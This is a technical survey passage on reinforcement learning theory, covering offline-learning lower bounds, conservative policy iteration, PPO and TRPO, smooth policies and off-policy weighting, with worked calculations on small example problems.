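Their construction has a single decision. Action 1 leads to a state with a known, steady reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group within a large set of intermediate states. From a state in the hidden group, the agent moves to X, which pays 1 per step, with probability α, and otherwise to Y, which pays nothing. From the other intermediate states, it moves to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. No policy can reach these other states, but they appear in the data alongside the hidden group. The problem comes in two versions:

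| | Hidden group's share of the intermediate states | α | β | Chance of X, Y and Z from a random intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Version 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

Action 1 has the value that action 2 would have if α were 3/8, so it is better than action 2 in version 1 and worse in version 2. The learner has to find out which version it faces, but the last column is the same for both. The records show some states that action 2 leads to, and they show where some intermediate states lead. But if there are very many intermediate states, the two kinds of record rarely concern the same state.

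Repeated records of one state would help distinguish the two versions. For example, two records from the same randomly chosen intermediate state both end in X with probability 1/32 in version 1 and 1/16 in version 2. But repeats are rare when there are many states. The reward in Z would also reveal the version, since it is 1/3 in version 1 and 1 in version 2. But the data contain no record of it, and concentrability does not require one because no policy can reach Z.

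The theorem states that with fewer than about N^(1/3) samples, where N is the number of states, every algorithm loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return in at least one of these problems. This holds even though K is at most 16 and the learner has only two candidate value functions. One of the two gives the exact action values of every policy, a much stronger condition than value realizability. Foster and colleagues note that this stronger condition and concentrability are together enough if the learner can start new episodes from the data distribution. So the difficulty comes from having only fixed records.

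A second theorem requires the data to come from a mixture of policies, which answers the objection that states no policy can reach would never appear in real data. Every state is then reachable, but the data can still contain far more of the misleading states than of the useful ones. The required number of samples is now polynomial in the number of states or exponential in K or in 1/(1 − γ), whichever is smallest.

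Stronger data coverage avoids the statistical difficulty that Foster and colleagues found. Pushforward concentrability requires that, from every state and action, the probability of moving to s′ is at most a constant times the frequency of s′ in the data. In 2021, Xie and Jiang gave an algorithm that needs only this condition and value realizability. Deterministic transitions also avoid the difficulty, given ordinary concentrability and value realizability. The worst-case problem has deterministic transitions, so this difficulty does not explain why it is hard.

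Requiring the data to cover every policy is often unrealistic, and many practical methods aim to require coverage of only the optimal one. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that under this weaker condition, even value realizability and Bellman completeness together are not enough. In their construction, the agent first chooses between two actions, one of which yields a slightly higher average reward, with a gap of Δ. The better action leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a final state where the recorded action is optimal. The other leads to a final state where the optimal action never occurs in the data, so the learner has to guess which of two actions it is.

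The learner has only four candidate value functions, one of which is correct, but it cannot tell which first action leads to the final state it can handle. To find out, it must either detect the small difference in reward, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or find the same intermediate state in separate records, which takes on the order of √N. When Δ = 0.01 and the number of states is very large, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 samples. In a longer version of the problem, even complete records of whole episodes can be insufficient.

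This result separates estimating the values from choosing a policy that performs well under every value function the data still allow. The paper bounds the loss by a sum of one term for each task and lists three conditions for each term, any one of which controls it. For instance, a large enough gap between the best and second-best action makes the choice easier. Any condition for one task can be combined with any for the other, which gives nine learnable settings, seven of them new. Pessimism, which lowers value estimates where the data give little support, is the usual practical response to partial coverage.

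### Finding the best policy in a class

A learner could avoid value functions and look for the best policy in a given class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) compares this with supervised learning, where a learner can find a nearly best classifier without assumptions about the data, as long as the class has bounded VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility). Reinforcement learning has no equally general result. Without further structure, a learner can act at random and reweight the results, treat every state separately, or try every policy in turn. The samples it needs then grow with the number of action sequences, states or policies, whichever number is smallest.

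Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether better access to the environment can make up for the missing assumptions. They considered several kinds of access:

- a generative model, which returns a sample reward and next state for any state and action the learner asks about,
- a local simulator, which lets the learner return to any state it has already seen,
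- resets, which let it start episodes from a given, well-spread distribution over states, and
- hybrid resets, which combine a local simulator with such a distribution.

The lower bounds use problems that work like combination locks. An episode has H steps with two actions each, and only one sequence of actions earns the full reward. If the states were few enough to list in a table, the learner could find that sequence one step at a time by checking which actions keep it on the correct path. But each hidden state produces observations from an enormous set, so the learner almost never sees the same observation twice and cannot tell whether it is still on the path. It has to try whole sequences, and for H = 30 there are about a billion of them.

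The first theorem concerns the generative model, so it also covers the weaker local simulator. The policy class satisfies policy completeness, and some reset distribution has a concentrability coefficient of only 2, but the learner doesn't know that distribution. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class and comes within 1/8 of the best return still needs a number of samples exponential in H. In the proof, the failed track has vastly more observations than the right one, so a learner that can query any observation will almost always pick one from the failed track and learn nothing from it. A 2024 result shows that polynomially many samples are enough in a problem with this kind of coverage if the learner has a local simulator and a value class that contains the optimal action values.

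The second theorem gives the learner a well-spread reset distribution with a coefficient of 6 but doesn't assume that the class contains an optimal policy. The number of samples is again exponential in H. The proof adds a decoy track that no policy can reach from the ordinary starting state. It follows the same rules as the right track, but its final reward is reversed. A reset puts the learner on the right track with probability 1/4, on the decoy track with probability 1/4 and on the failed track, where the final reward is a coin flip, with probability 1/2. The correct sequence then earns 1 with probability

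1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

If only the last action is wrong, the first two terms swap, and any other sequence ends in a coin flip. The average reward is therefore 1/2 for every sequence, and the learner cannot use the resets to find the correct one.

Because the decoy track requires the opposite final action, the class in this proof contains no policy that is optimal in every state, which left open whether policy realizability would help. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that it does not help if the only other assumption is that the reset distribution covers what every policy visits, even with a coefficient of at most 4. In Li's construction, a reset in the first half of the episode gives the same reward distribution for every action sequence except the fully correct one. The learner must therefore guess all the remaining actions that matter,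 roughly half an episode's worth or more, to notice any difference. Resets in the second half are uninformative.

With pushforward concentrability, policy realizability does reduce the number of samples needed, from exponential in H to exponential in √H. The algorithm works backwards through the episode in blocks of √H steps and tries random actions within each block. Errors can then multiply only at block boundaries, instead of at every step as in policy search by dynamic programming. The improvement is large, but the method is still impractical. For H = 100, two actions and a coefficient of 2, the main factor in the upper bound is 4²⁰, or about a trillion. Li states that GPT 5.6 Pro was used to obtain the results, and the paper only sketches the proofs of the lower bounds, so the lower bounds need independent checking. The proof of the upper bound is short and complete.

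Krishnamurthy and colleagues also have a positive result for Block MDPs, in which a small number of hidden states generate all observations and each observation belongs to exactly one hidden state. The combination locks are Block MDPs. If the learner has hybrid resets and the reset distribution satisfies pushforward concentrability, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, H, and the logarithm of the number of policies. The policy class need not satisfy policy completeness or contain an optimal policy.

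The algorithm builds a small table-based model from sampled observations, working backwards from the end of the episode. The model only has to predict the return of every policy in the class to within a small error, not reproduce the environment in detail. The learner then picks the policy with the highest predicted return. The local simulator makes this possible by letting the learner return to the same observation and try different actions there. In the lock with the decoy track, for example, repeated trials from one final observation show whether it belongs to the right, decoy or failed track, which single visits to fresh observations cannot reveal. Games and simulated robots can allow this, but a learner that works only with records of past medical treatment cannot return to an earlier state.

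## Changing the policy in small or smooth steps

Approximate policy iteration replaces the whole policy in every round, so a single bad comparison between actions can turn the best policy into the worst. Many methods therefore limit the change per round. Some mix a little of the greedy policy into the old one, some restrict how far the new policy can be from the old one, and others let the action probabilities vary smoothly with the value estimates. With accurate values, these limits can guarantee improvement or convergence. In the worst-case problem, however, the wrong action has the higher estimated value, and even a small step towards it makes the policy worse.

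### The performance-difference lemma

The advantage of action a in state s is the difference between its action value and the state's value:

A_π(s, a) = q_π(s, a) − v_π(s)

It is positive if the agent gains by taking a once and then returning to π. The performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford used in 2002, expresses the gap between any two policies in terms of these advantages. If J(π) is the expected return of π from the start, then

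J(π′) − J(π) = Σ_t γᵗ E[ A_π(s_t, a_t) ]

where the new policy π′ generates the states and actions. The proof is short. On average, each advantage equals the reward plus γ times the old value of the next state, minus the old value of the current state. Along an episode the old values cancel, except for the value of the first state. What remains is the return of π′ minus the return of π.

In the worst-case problem, let π be the policy that always goes left. The true advantage of going right in A is 2, and all later advantages are zero because the agent has no further choice. A policy that goes right with probability ρ therefore earns 2ρ more than π.

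The lemma holds for changes of any size, but it averages the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy visits. Before the switch, the agent only has data from states that the old policy visits. This mismatch can cause trouble even when every value is exact. Suppose an episode starts in state S, where action a ends it with no reward, and action b gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to state T. In T, action a ends the episode with no reward, and action b ends it with a reward of −1. The policy class forces the agent to use the same action probabilities in both states.

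Under "always a", the agent visits only S, where b has a true advantage of 0.1. Switching completely to b gives a return of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. If the agent chooses b with probability β, its return is 0.1β − β², which is positive for β between 0 and 0.1 and peaks at 0.0025 when β = 0.05. A small step helps here because it barely changes which states the agent visits.

### Conservative policy iteration

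Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration uses this idea. The agent can start episodes from a reset distribution, and J now means the expected return from there. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy π from the reset distribution and collect states that it visits.
2. Find the policy π̄ in the class whose actions have the highest average advantage over these states. Call this average G.
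3. Stop if G is below a chosen threshold.
4. Otherwise, switch to the mixture (1 − α)π + απ̄, which follows π̄ with probability α in each state.

The agent samples one state from the discounted state distribution of π by following π from a reset and stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step. This takes 1/(1 − γ) transitions on average, according to *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*.

An improvement bound follows from the lemma. Let g(s) be the average advantage of π̄'s action in state s, and let m be the largest absolute value of g. The old policy's own average advantage is zero in every state, so the mixture's is αg(s). With probability (1 − α)ᵗ, the mixture has chosen only the old policy's actions in the first t steps, and then the distribution of states is the same as before. Otherwise the average of g can differ from its old value by at most 2m. Adding this up over time gives

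J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × ( G − 2αγm/(1 − γ) )

The expected gain is proportional to α, while the possible damage from visiting different states is proportional to α². The bound is largest for

α = (1 − γ)G / (4γm)

as long as this is at most 1, and the guaranteed improvement is then G²/(8γm). With γ = 0.9, m = 1 and G = 0.1, the step size α is about 0.28% and the guaranteed improvement about 0.0014. With γ = 0.99, α falls to about 0.025%.

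The stopping rule ensures that the method ends. If the threshold is τ, every round before the stop raises the return by at least τ²/(8γm). The return is bounded above, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/τ².

What the stop implies depends on the policy class. If the class satisfies policy completeness, it contains the greedy improvement of the current policy, so a small G means that no choice of actions offers much on average. Applying the lemma to the optimal policy then bounds the loss by

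Cτ / (1 − γ)²

C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to that state's probability under the reset distribution. One factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up advantages over time. The other appears because only a share 1 − γ of the agent's data is certain to come directly from the resets. Unlike in approximate policy iteration, the data don't have to cover every policy.

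### The five-state problems in small steps

The lemma uses true advantages, which an agent with shared value estimates doesn't have. Young and Sutton did not test policy mixtures, so the following results are new calculations from their formulas for the shared values.

In the worst-case problem, the greedy policy is "always left" for every mixture, so each round multiplies ρ by 1 − α. If the agent starts with the optimal policy and α = 0.1, its return falls from 2 to 1.8 after one round and to about 0.7 after ten. After 44 rounds, it goes right less than 1% of the time. With α = 0.01, reaching that point takes 459 rounds. Conservative mixing only delays the failure here, though a designer who monitors the return has more time to notice it.

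In the oscillating problem, the greedy policy is "always right" for ρ below ½ and "always left" above it, so small steps move ρ towards ½ from both sides. With α = 0.1, ρ soon alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53. With decreasing steps, it converges to ½, where the return is 1 and where the actor-critics also settled. In the problem with two fixed points, an agent that starts at ρ = 0.2 still moves to the worse policy, but more slowly.

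With true advantages, the same steps move the policy toward right instead. If the agent returns to A, tries each action and records the complete return, it observes 0 for left and 2 for right. Right then has an advantage of 2(1 − ρ), and with α = 0.1 an agent that starts with "always left" goes right more than 99% of the time after 44 rounds. A full greedy step would achieve this in one round. The outcome in the worst-case problem therefore depends on how the agent measures the advantages. When the agent always goes right, the shared values give left an advantage of +1, although its true advantage is −2, so the G in the improvement bound is wrong and the bound doesn't apply.

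### Safe policy iteration, TRPO and PPO

The bound above makes the steps very small because it uses the largest advantage in any state and assumes that every greedy action could change the agent's future completely. The safe policy iteration of Pirotta and colleagues uses a tighter bound, which allows larger steps. For example, if the greedy policy differs from the old one only in a few rarely visited states, even a complete switch changes little. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* calls the original step size and stopping condition conservative in practice and recommends a line search or a small fixed α.

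Eshwar and colleagues summarise experiments from 2021 in which ordinary policy iteration often learned quickly but could stall or oscillate. Conservative and safe policy iteration changed the policy more slowly and reached better policies in some domains. They also note that the theory behind both methods requires accurate values for essentially every state-action pair, which function approximation rarely provides. They cite a 2018 result that conservative policy iteration loses its guarantee of improvement at each step when the improvement step looks more than one action ahead, even when the values are stored in a table.

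A mixture of policies is also awkward to store, because the agent has to keep every policy it has mixed in. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) instead adjusts the parameters of a single policy network. It searches for the policy with the highest estimated average advantage over recently visited states, while limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the old and new policies' action probabilities differ. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces this limit with a simpler objective that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%.

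TRPO and PPO lose the guarantee because they use a fixed limit instead of a step size calculated from an improvement bound, and because they usually estimate advantages with an approximate value network. Eshwar and colleagues see the second change as a basic gap between theory and practice, since these algorithms derive from a method whose proof assumes exact values. Their own conservative variant, which a later section examines, adds the approximation error to the bound.

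The worst-case problem illustrates a possible consequence of this gap. Suppose an agent starts at ρ = 0.99, computes one-step advantages from the shared values, and may change its policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.01 per update. It reaches ρ = 0.01 after roughly 20 updates, all within the limit.

Most implementations of PPO don't rely only on one-step advantages, however. They average estimates from several lookahead lengths, with a parameter λ that shifts weight towards complete returns. On a path of three steps, the weights for looking one, two and three steps ahead are 1 − λ, λ(1 − λ) and λ². With the shared values, left leads by 1 at the first two lengths and trails by 2 at the third, so its overall lead is

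(1 − λ) + λ(1 − λ) − 2λ² = 1 − 3λ²

Left looks better only if λ is below about 0.58. At the common setting of 0.95, right looks better by about 1.7, and the agent moves towards the optimal policy. PPO would therefore solve this problem because of its advantage estimates, not its small steps. This protection is weaker on long paths because, with λ = 0.95, the complete return gets 90% of the weight on a three-step path but only 8% on a 50-step path.

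Another way to limit the change is to multiply the probability of each action by e^(Q/η), where Q is the action's estimated value and a larger η makes the change smaller, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* connects this rule to TRPO and refines the rule by multiplying each estimated advantage by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the estimate is more uncertain. The paper reports better aggregate performance in Go and chess with a variant of AlphaZero, and in ten simulated control tasks with an actor-critic.

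The refinement assumes that evaluation errors average out to zero, but the errors in the worst-case problem are systematic. The shared values give the action "right" an estimated advantage of −(1 − ρ) and the action "left" an estimated advantage of ρ. Multiplying these advantages by positive factors cannot change their signs, so the agent still moves left. With the unrefined rule and η = 10, an agent that starts at ρ = 0.99 goes left more often than right after 46 rounds.

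### Policy search by dynamic programming

Conservative policy iteration improves one policy for the whole episode. Policy search by dynamic programming, which Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues introduced in 2003, instead learns a separate policy for each time step and works backwards from the last. For each step h of an episode with H steps, it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw states for step h from the reset distribution and take a random action in each.
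2. Follow the policies already learned for the later steps and record the complete return.
3. Select the policy from the class that would have earned the highest average return on these records.

The method fixes the behaviour after step h before it chooses an action for step h, so a later change cannot invalidate the comparison. In the worst-case problem, B, C, D and E offer no choice. At A the method compares the complete returns of 0 and 2, without using the shared values, and selects right.

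Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the standard guarantee, which assumes that the policy selected at each step is within e of the best one in the class, averaged over the resets. If the class also satisfies policy completeness and the concentrability coefficient is C, the final loss is at most HCe. With n samples per step, e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For H = 10 and C = 10, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires e to be at most 0.001. This is demanding, but the required e shrinks only in proportion to 1/(HC).

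### Better coefficients and more rounds

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, which Scherrer published in 2014, compares these methods for problems without a fixed end. The infinite-horizon version of policy search by dynamic programming puts each newly learned policy in front of the earlier ones. The agent follows the sequence and then starts it again. In the comparison, e stands for the error of one greedy step, meaning the amount by which the selected actions fall short of the best ones on average. The true values of the current policy define this shortfall. Up to constant factors, the main results are:

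| Method | Bound on the loss | Policies that the data must cover | Rounds | Policies in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | Ce/(1 − γ)² | Every sequence of policies | log(1/e)/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | Ce/(1 − γ)² | Only the optimal policy | γ/e² | One per round |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | C e log(1/e)/(1 − γ)² | Only the optimal policy | log(1/e)/(1 − γ) | One per round |
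| Cycling through the last m policies | Ce/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)) | Every sequence of policies | log(1/e)/(1 − γ) | m |

The coefficient C differs from row to row because it depends on which policies the data must cover. Every problem has a reset distribution that makes the coefficient in the two middle rows finite, but the coefficient for approximate policy iteration may be infinite. The guarantee for conservative policy iteration can therefore be arbitrarily better.

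Conservative policy iteration has a better guarantee than approximate policy iteration but needs many more rounds. For γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, it needs about 9,000 rounds, compared with about 46 for approximate policy iteration. Policy search by dynamic programming has nearly the same guarantee as the conservative method and needs about as few rounds as approximate policy iteration, so in theory it is the best of the three. However, it has to store one policy per round, which can become a problem when γ is close to 1. Another option is to cycle through the last m policies, where a larger m improves the guarantee but takes more memory.

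All these bounds assume a small e. In the worst-case problem with shared values, the greedy step chooses left in A, where the true value of left is 2 lower than that of right. The error e is therefore 2 times the weight of A for any step size α.

### When policy completeness fails

The worst-case problem satisfies policy completeness, so it cannot show what happens to conservative policy iteration and policy search by dynamic programming when policy completeness fails. Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed two problems in which the policy class contains an optimal policy but not every greedy improvement.

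The smaller example has two time steps and two actions, 0 and 1. The states and rewards below reproduce the reported averages. Each policy in the class chooses one action per time step and takes it in every state of that step.

| State | Share of resets at its step | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | Go to Y | Go to X |
| Unreachable | 3/4 | Go to X | Go to Z |
| X | 1/2 | Reward 1 | Reward 1 + δ |
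| Y | 1/2 | Reward 0 | Reward δ |
| Z | 0 | Reward 0 | Reward 2 |

Here δ is a tiny positive number, and the rewards given are averages of noisy rewards. Action 1 is optimal in every state. Policy search by dynamic programming begins with the second step, where action 0 has an average reward of ½ and action 1 of ½ + δ. With limited samples, noise can easily make action 0 look better.

Suppose the method selects action 0 for the second step. In the first step, the average return is then ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾ for action 0 and ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = ¼ for action 1, so the method selects action 0 again. From the real start, the agent goes to Y and earns nothing, although it could have earned 1 + δ. The correct improvement would be action 1 in the start state and action 0 in the unreachable one, but the class doesn't contain this policy. Since δ can be as small as we like, no fixed number of samples prevents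 the error.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues remark, without writing out a proof, that conservative policy iteration stops immediately in their constructions if it starts with action 0 everywhere. This is easy to check in the two-step example, where switching to action 1 in the first step changes the average return by ¼ − ¾ = −½ and switching in the second step raises it by only δ. If the threshold is above δ, the method stops in the first round with a return of zero.

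A sensible reset distribution would arguably exclude states that no policy can reach, so the larger construction uses only resets that a mixture of policies from the class could produce. Under this condition, policy search by dynamic programming needs at most a polynomial number of samples in C^H, so it at least becomes reliable with enough data. The construction shows that this method cannot avoid exponential growth in H.

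Each step of this problem has a common state, which receives more than half of the resets, and a rare state, which receives a share of 1/C. Action 1 is again optimal everywhere:

- In the rare state, action 1 secures a large reward and action 0 secures nothing.
- In the common state, action 0 secures a reward immediately, while action 1 leads to the rare state of the next step.

The rewards are larger by a factor of roughly C for each step closer to the start. Let e again be the error that the selection may make. In the last step, action 1 is better only in the rare state, where its advantage is Ce. This state has a share of 1/C, so the average difference is e, which is small enough for the selection to return action 0.

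One step earlier, taking action 1 in the common state leads to a rare state where the agent will now throw the reward away. Action 0 looks much better in the common state because it secures a reward of Ce. Action 1 is still better in the rare state, but that state's small share gives it only half as much influence. The method selects action 0 again, this time because its average value is clearly higher. The mistake spreads back to the first step in the same way, and the amount at stake grows by a factor of roughly C with each step back. For H = 4 and C = 20, the final loss is more than 5,700 times e.

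To keep the final loss below a given level, e must be exponentially small in H, which requires exponentially many samples. But the proof assumes that the selection always returns the worst policy its error allows, and random sampling errors would not always be so unfavourable. The problem also has few enough states to list in a table, and the algorithm that Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose solves it with polynomially many samples. The failure therefore comes from learning policies backwards, step by step, and not from a lack of information.

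### Smooth policies

Instead of limiting each step, one can choose a policy that varies smoothly with the estimates. A softmax policy with temperature T chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). With two actions, it goes right with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(lead/T))

where "lead" is the estimated lead of left over right. At high temperatures the policy is nearly random, and at low temperatures it is nearly greedy.

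*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* proves that Sarsa with linear approximation has a fixed point and converges. It is a corrected version of a 2008 paper by Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, with a revised proof and more precise assumptions. The existence proof uses each policy's landmark, the point that the parameters move towards while that policy stays fixed. All landmarks lie within a fixed distance of zero, and with a smooth policy the landmark changes continuously with the parameters. Brouwer's theorem then implies that some parameter vector is the landmark of its own policy.

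Convergence needs more than continuity, because the landmark can move away while the learner approaches it. The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the largest ratio between a change in its action probabilities and the change in the parameters that caused it. Let c be the strength of the pull towards the landmark of the current policy, and let λ measure how strongly the updates change with the policy (this λ is unrelated to PPO's). If θ* is a fixed point, the squared distance of θ from θ* changes at a rate of at most

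−2(c − λ) × squared distance

Since λ is proportional to the Lipschitz constant, a sufficiently smooth policy makes λ smaller than c, and Sarsa then converges with probability 1. The proof's value for c contains the factor 1 − γ, so the more weight the agent gives to distant rewards, the smoother the policy has to be. According to the paper, the result fails if exploration decays to zero, because the policy then approaches the greedy one and its probabilities start to change abruptly.

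*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2023) describes an earlier result by Perkins and Precup for a version of Sarsa that finishes evaluating each policy before changing it. Each round multiplies the distance between any two policies by at most a factor proportional to the Lipschitz constant and the size of the rewards. When this factor is below 1, the policies get closer every round, so the algorithm converges to the same policy from any starting policy.

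The oscillating problem shows this threshold exactly. Left's lead is 2ρ − 1, so a softmax agent that evaluates each policy completely moves from ρ to

new ρ = 1 / (1 + e^((2ρ − 1)/T))

The fixed point is ρ = ½ at every temperature. The largest slope of this response is 1/(2T), so the policy is guaranteed to converge from every start if T is above ½. At T = 0.25 it instead settles into a cycle, going right about 98% of the time in one round and 2% in the next. The smoother policy with T above ½ reaches the fixed point, but earns only 1 out of a possible 2 there.

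Zhang and colleagues point out that the smoothness condition is restrictive. For a softmax policy that explores with probability ε, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the value estimates is (1 − ε)/T, so a small constant requires a high temperature. If the estimates are also bounded, the policy can't differ much from random behaviour. For instance, with two actions whose estimates differ by at most 3, a softmax policy at T = 10 chooses the better one at most 57% of the time. Practical systems use much sharper policies. Zhang and colleagues mention a robot-control study with temperatures from 0.05 down to 0.01, and Atari agents with ε = 0.01. An ε-greedy policy is the limit of softmax policies with ever larger Lipschitz constants, so the convergence theorems don't apply to it.

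In the worst-case problem, smoothness creates no difficulty for convergence. Left leads by 1 for every ρ, so the softmax response doesn't depend on the current policy at all, and the agent reaches its only fixed point in one round. The quality of this point depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | ρ with shared values | Return with shared values | Return with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
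| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 2.00 |

Lowering the temperature improves the policy when the agent uses true values, but makes it worse when the agent uses shared values, because the agent then acts more consistently on a wrong ranking of the actions. At every temperature, the agent earns less than the return of 1 it would get by choosing at random. In the scaled version, where going right is worth M, the softmax agent at temperature 1 goes right only 27% of the time. Its loss is 0.73M, which grows with M, so using a smooth policy does not bound the loss either.

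## Weighting errors by the states the decision depends on

Smaller or smoother policy steps leave the value estimates as they are, and in the worst-case problem the estimates are what is wrong. When the agent always goes right, evaluation fits C and E exactly, but the decision in A compares B with C. An obvious remedy is to make errors in B and C count for more. Four kinds of method change where errors count:

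- **Fixed weighting** uses data from one behaviour policy that never changes, so improving the learned policy does not shift the weights.
- **Emphatic weighting** multiplies each update by a number that depends on how much the designer cares about the state and how much other estimates rely on it.
- **Density-ratio correction** multiplies each update by the ratio between how often the target policy visits the state and how often the data contain it.
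- **Resets and policy covers** change the data themselves, by starting episodes in other states or by collecting data with many different policies.

Most of these methods were designed to stabilize estimates or aid exploration, not to solve this problem. Young and Sutton mention that a fixed weighting might help, but they do not test it. The results below for the five-state problems are therefore new calculations.

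### How much weight B and C need

Suppose first that evaluation uses complete returns. Let a be B's share of the total weight that B and E have together, and b be C's share of the weight of C and D. Each shared value is a weighted average of two true values:

shared value of B and E = 3(1 − a)

shared value of C and D = 3b − 1

Right's lead over left is 3(a + b) − 4, so the agent goes right only if a + b is above 4/3. Equal weights for all four states give 1.5 for left and 0.5 for right, which is still the wrong order. If B and C each have the same share w, the agent goes right only when w exceeds 2/3, which means that B and C must count more than twice as much as E and D.

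No policy produces such weights. An agent that enters B also passes through D, and one that enters C also passes through E. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, then a = 1 − ρ and b = ρ, so a + b is always 1. Mixing data from many policies does not change this. Extra episodes that start in B or C don't help, because they continue to D or E. Extra episodes that start in D or E make things worse. In all these cases, left keeps a lead of at least 1.

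To get the right answer, the learner has to treat states in the same episode differently. For example, it could fit the shared values only to the returns from B and C and ignore the records of D and E. The estimates would then be 0 for left and 2 for right. This is easy here because A is the only state with a choice. In a problem with a choice in every state, almost every state follows some decision, and it is much less clear which errors to ignore.

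### One-step targets defeat every weighting

Now suppose evaluation bootstraps after one step. Let x be the shared value of B and E, and y the shared value of C and D. The target for B is then 1 + y and the target for C is x − 1, while E and D have exact targets of 3 and −1. The best fit solves the same equations as Bertsekas's aggregation method, with a and b as the weights of B and C. This gives x = 3(1 − a)/(1 − ab) and y = bx − 1, so right's lead is

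y − x = −1 − 3(1 − a)(1 − b)/(1 − ab)

This is at most −1. If a and b are both 1, the equations have many solutions, but left leads by 1 in each of them.

This is because y is an average of x − 1 and −1, both of which are at least 1 below x, since x is never negative. Putting all the weight on C does not help because C's target contains the estimate for E, which is also the estimate for B. The comparison between left and right therefore depends on that shared estimate, which is wrong. With a discount factor below 1, the numbers change, but left still has the higher estimate for every weighting.

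Many methods use a mixture of short and long targets. In TD(λ), the parameter λ shifts weight from one-step targets towards complete returns, as in the advantage estimates that PPO uses. In the worst-case problem, B's target becomes (1 − λ)(1 + y) + λ × 0 and C's becomes (1 − λ)(x − 1) + λ × 2. If B and C each have share w, solving the two equations shows that right wins only if

w > 2/(1 + 2λ)

| λ | Share that B and C each need |
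|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | No share is enough |
| 0.6 | More than 0.91 |
| 0.7 | More than 0.83 |
| 0.9 | More than 0.71 |
| 1 | More than 0.67 |

Both the weights and the targets have to change, because equal weights fail even at λ = 1, and one-step targets fail even if B and C have nearly all the weight.

### Density ratios restore the on-policy weights

An agent often has data from one policy and wants to evaluate another. Density-ratio correction makes the data look as if the target policy π had collected them. With linear approximation the update is

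θ ← θ + η × d_π(s)/d_data(s) × π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) × δ φ(s)

The first ratio compares how often π visits the state with how often the state appears in the data. The second compares how likely π and the behaviour policy π_b are to take the action. The temporal-difference error δ is the one-step target minus the current estimate, and φ(s) is the state's feature vector. If both ratios are exact, the average update is the same as in on-policy learning, where linear temporal-difference learning converges.

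*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) describes a 2001 proposal of this kind, which computed the weights from products of action-probability ratios along the agent's path. Researchers abandoned it because the variance was very high. For example, suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy always takes the same one. After ten steps, the product is 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and zero otherwise.

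Even exact ratios do not help in the worst-case problem. If the data contain left and right moves equally often and the target policy always goes right, the state ratio is 2 for C and E and 0 for B and D. The correction therefore discards all data from the left path, and B gets the value 3 from E. The failure remains because the correction restores the on-policy distribution, which causes it.

### Gradient methods and a fixed behaviour policy

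Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*, changed the update rule rather than the data distribution. Their algorithm, Greedy-GQ, learns action values for a greedy target policy from data collected by a separate, fixed behaviour policy. It minimises the projected Bellman error, which is the squared distance between the current estimates and the approximator's closest fit to their one-step targets. Distances are weighted by how often the behaviour policy visits each state-action pair.

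A single transition does not provide an unbiased estimate of this error's gradient because, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Q(σ, λ)*, explain for a related algorithm, the gradient contains a product of averages. Greedy-GQ therefore learns part of the product in a second parameter vector u:

θ ← θ + α [ δφ − γ(u·φ)φ′ ]

u ← u + β [ δ − u·φ ] φ

Here φ is the feature vector of the current state-action pair, φ′ is that of the next state with its greedy action, and δ is the error that Q-learning uses. Without the term containing u, the first line would be ordinary Q-learning.

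Maei and colleagues prove that Greedy-GQ's parameters stay bounded and converge with probability 1 to stationary points of the projected Bellman error. Among other conditions, the features must not be redundant, and the step size α must shrink faster than β. The result rules out the divergence that can occur in Q-learning. But the error is not a convex function of the parameters, so a stationary point need not be its global minimum, and the theorem does not cover the return of the greedy policy. Where the error reaches zero, the estimates solve the same equation that Q-learning would solve if it converged, so Greedy-GQ does not give the learner a better target.

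In the worst-case problem, take γ = 0.9 and a behaviour policy that goes each way half the time. The projected Bellman error has only one stationary point because no estimate bootstraps from A, the only state with a choice. The values there are as follows:

| Action in A | Greedy-GQ's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.75 | 0.09 |
| Right | −0.11 | 1.53 |

A different behaviour policy changes only the shares a and b, and one-step targets favour left for all of them.

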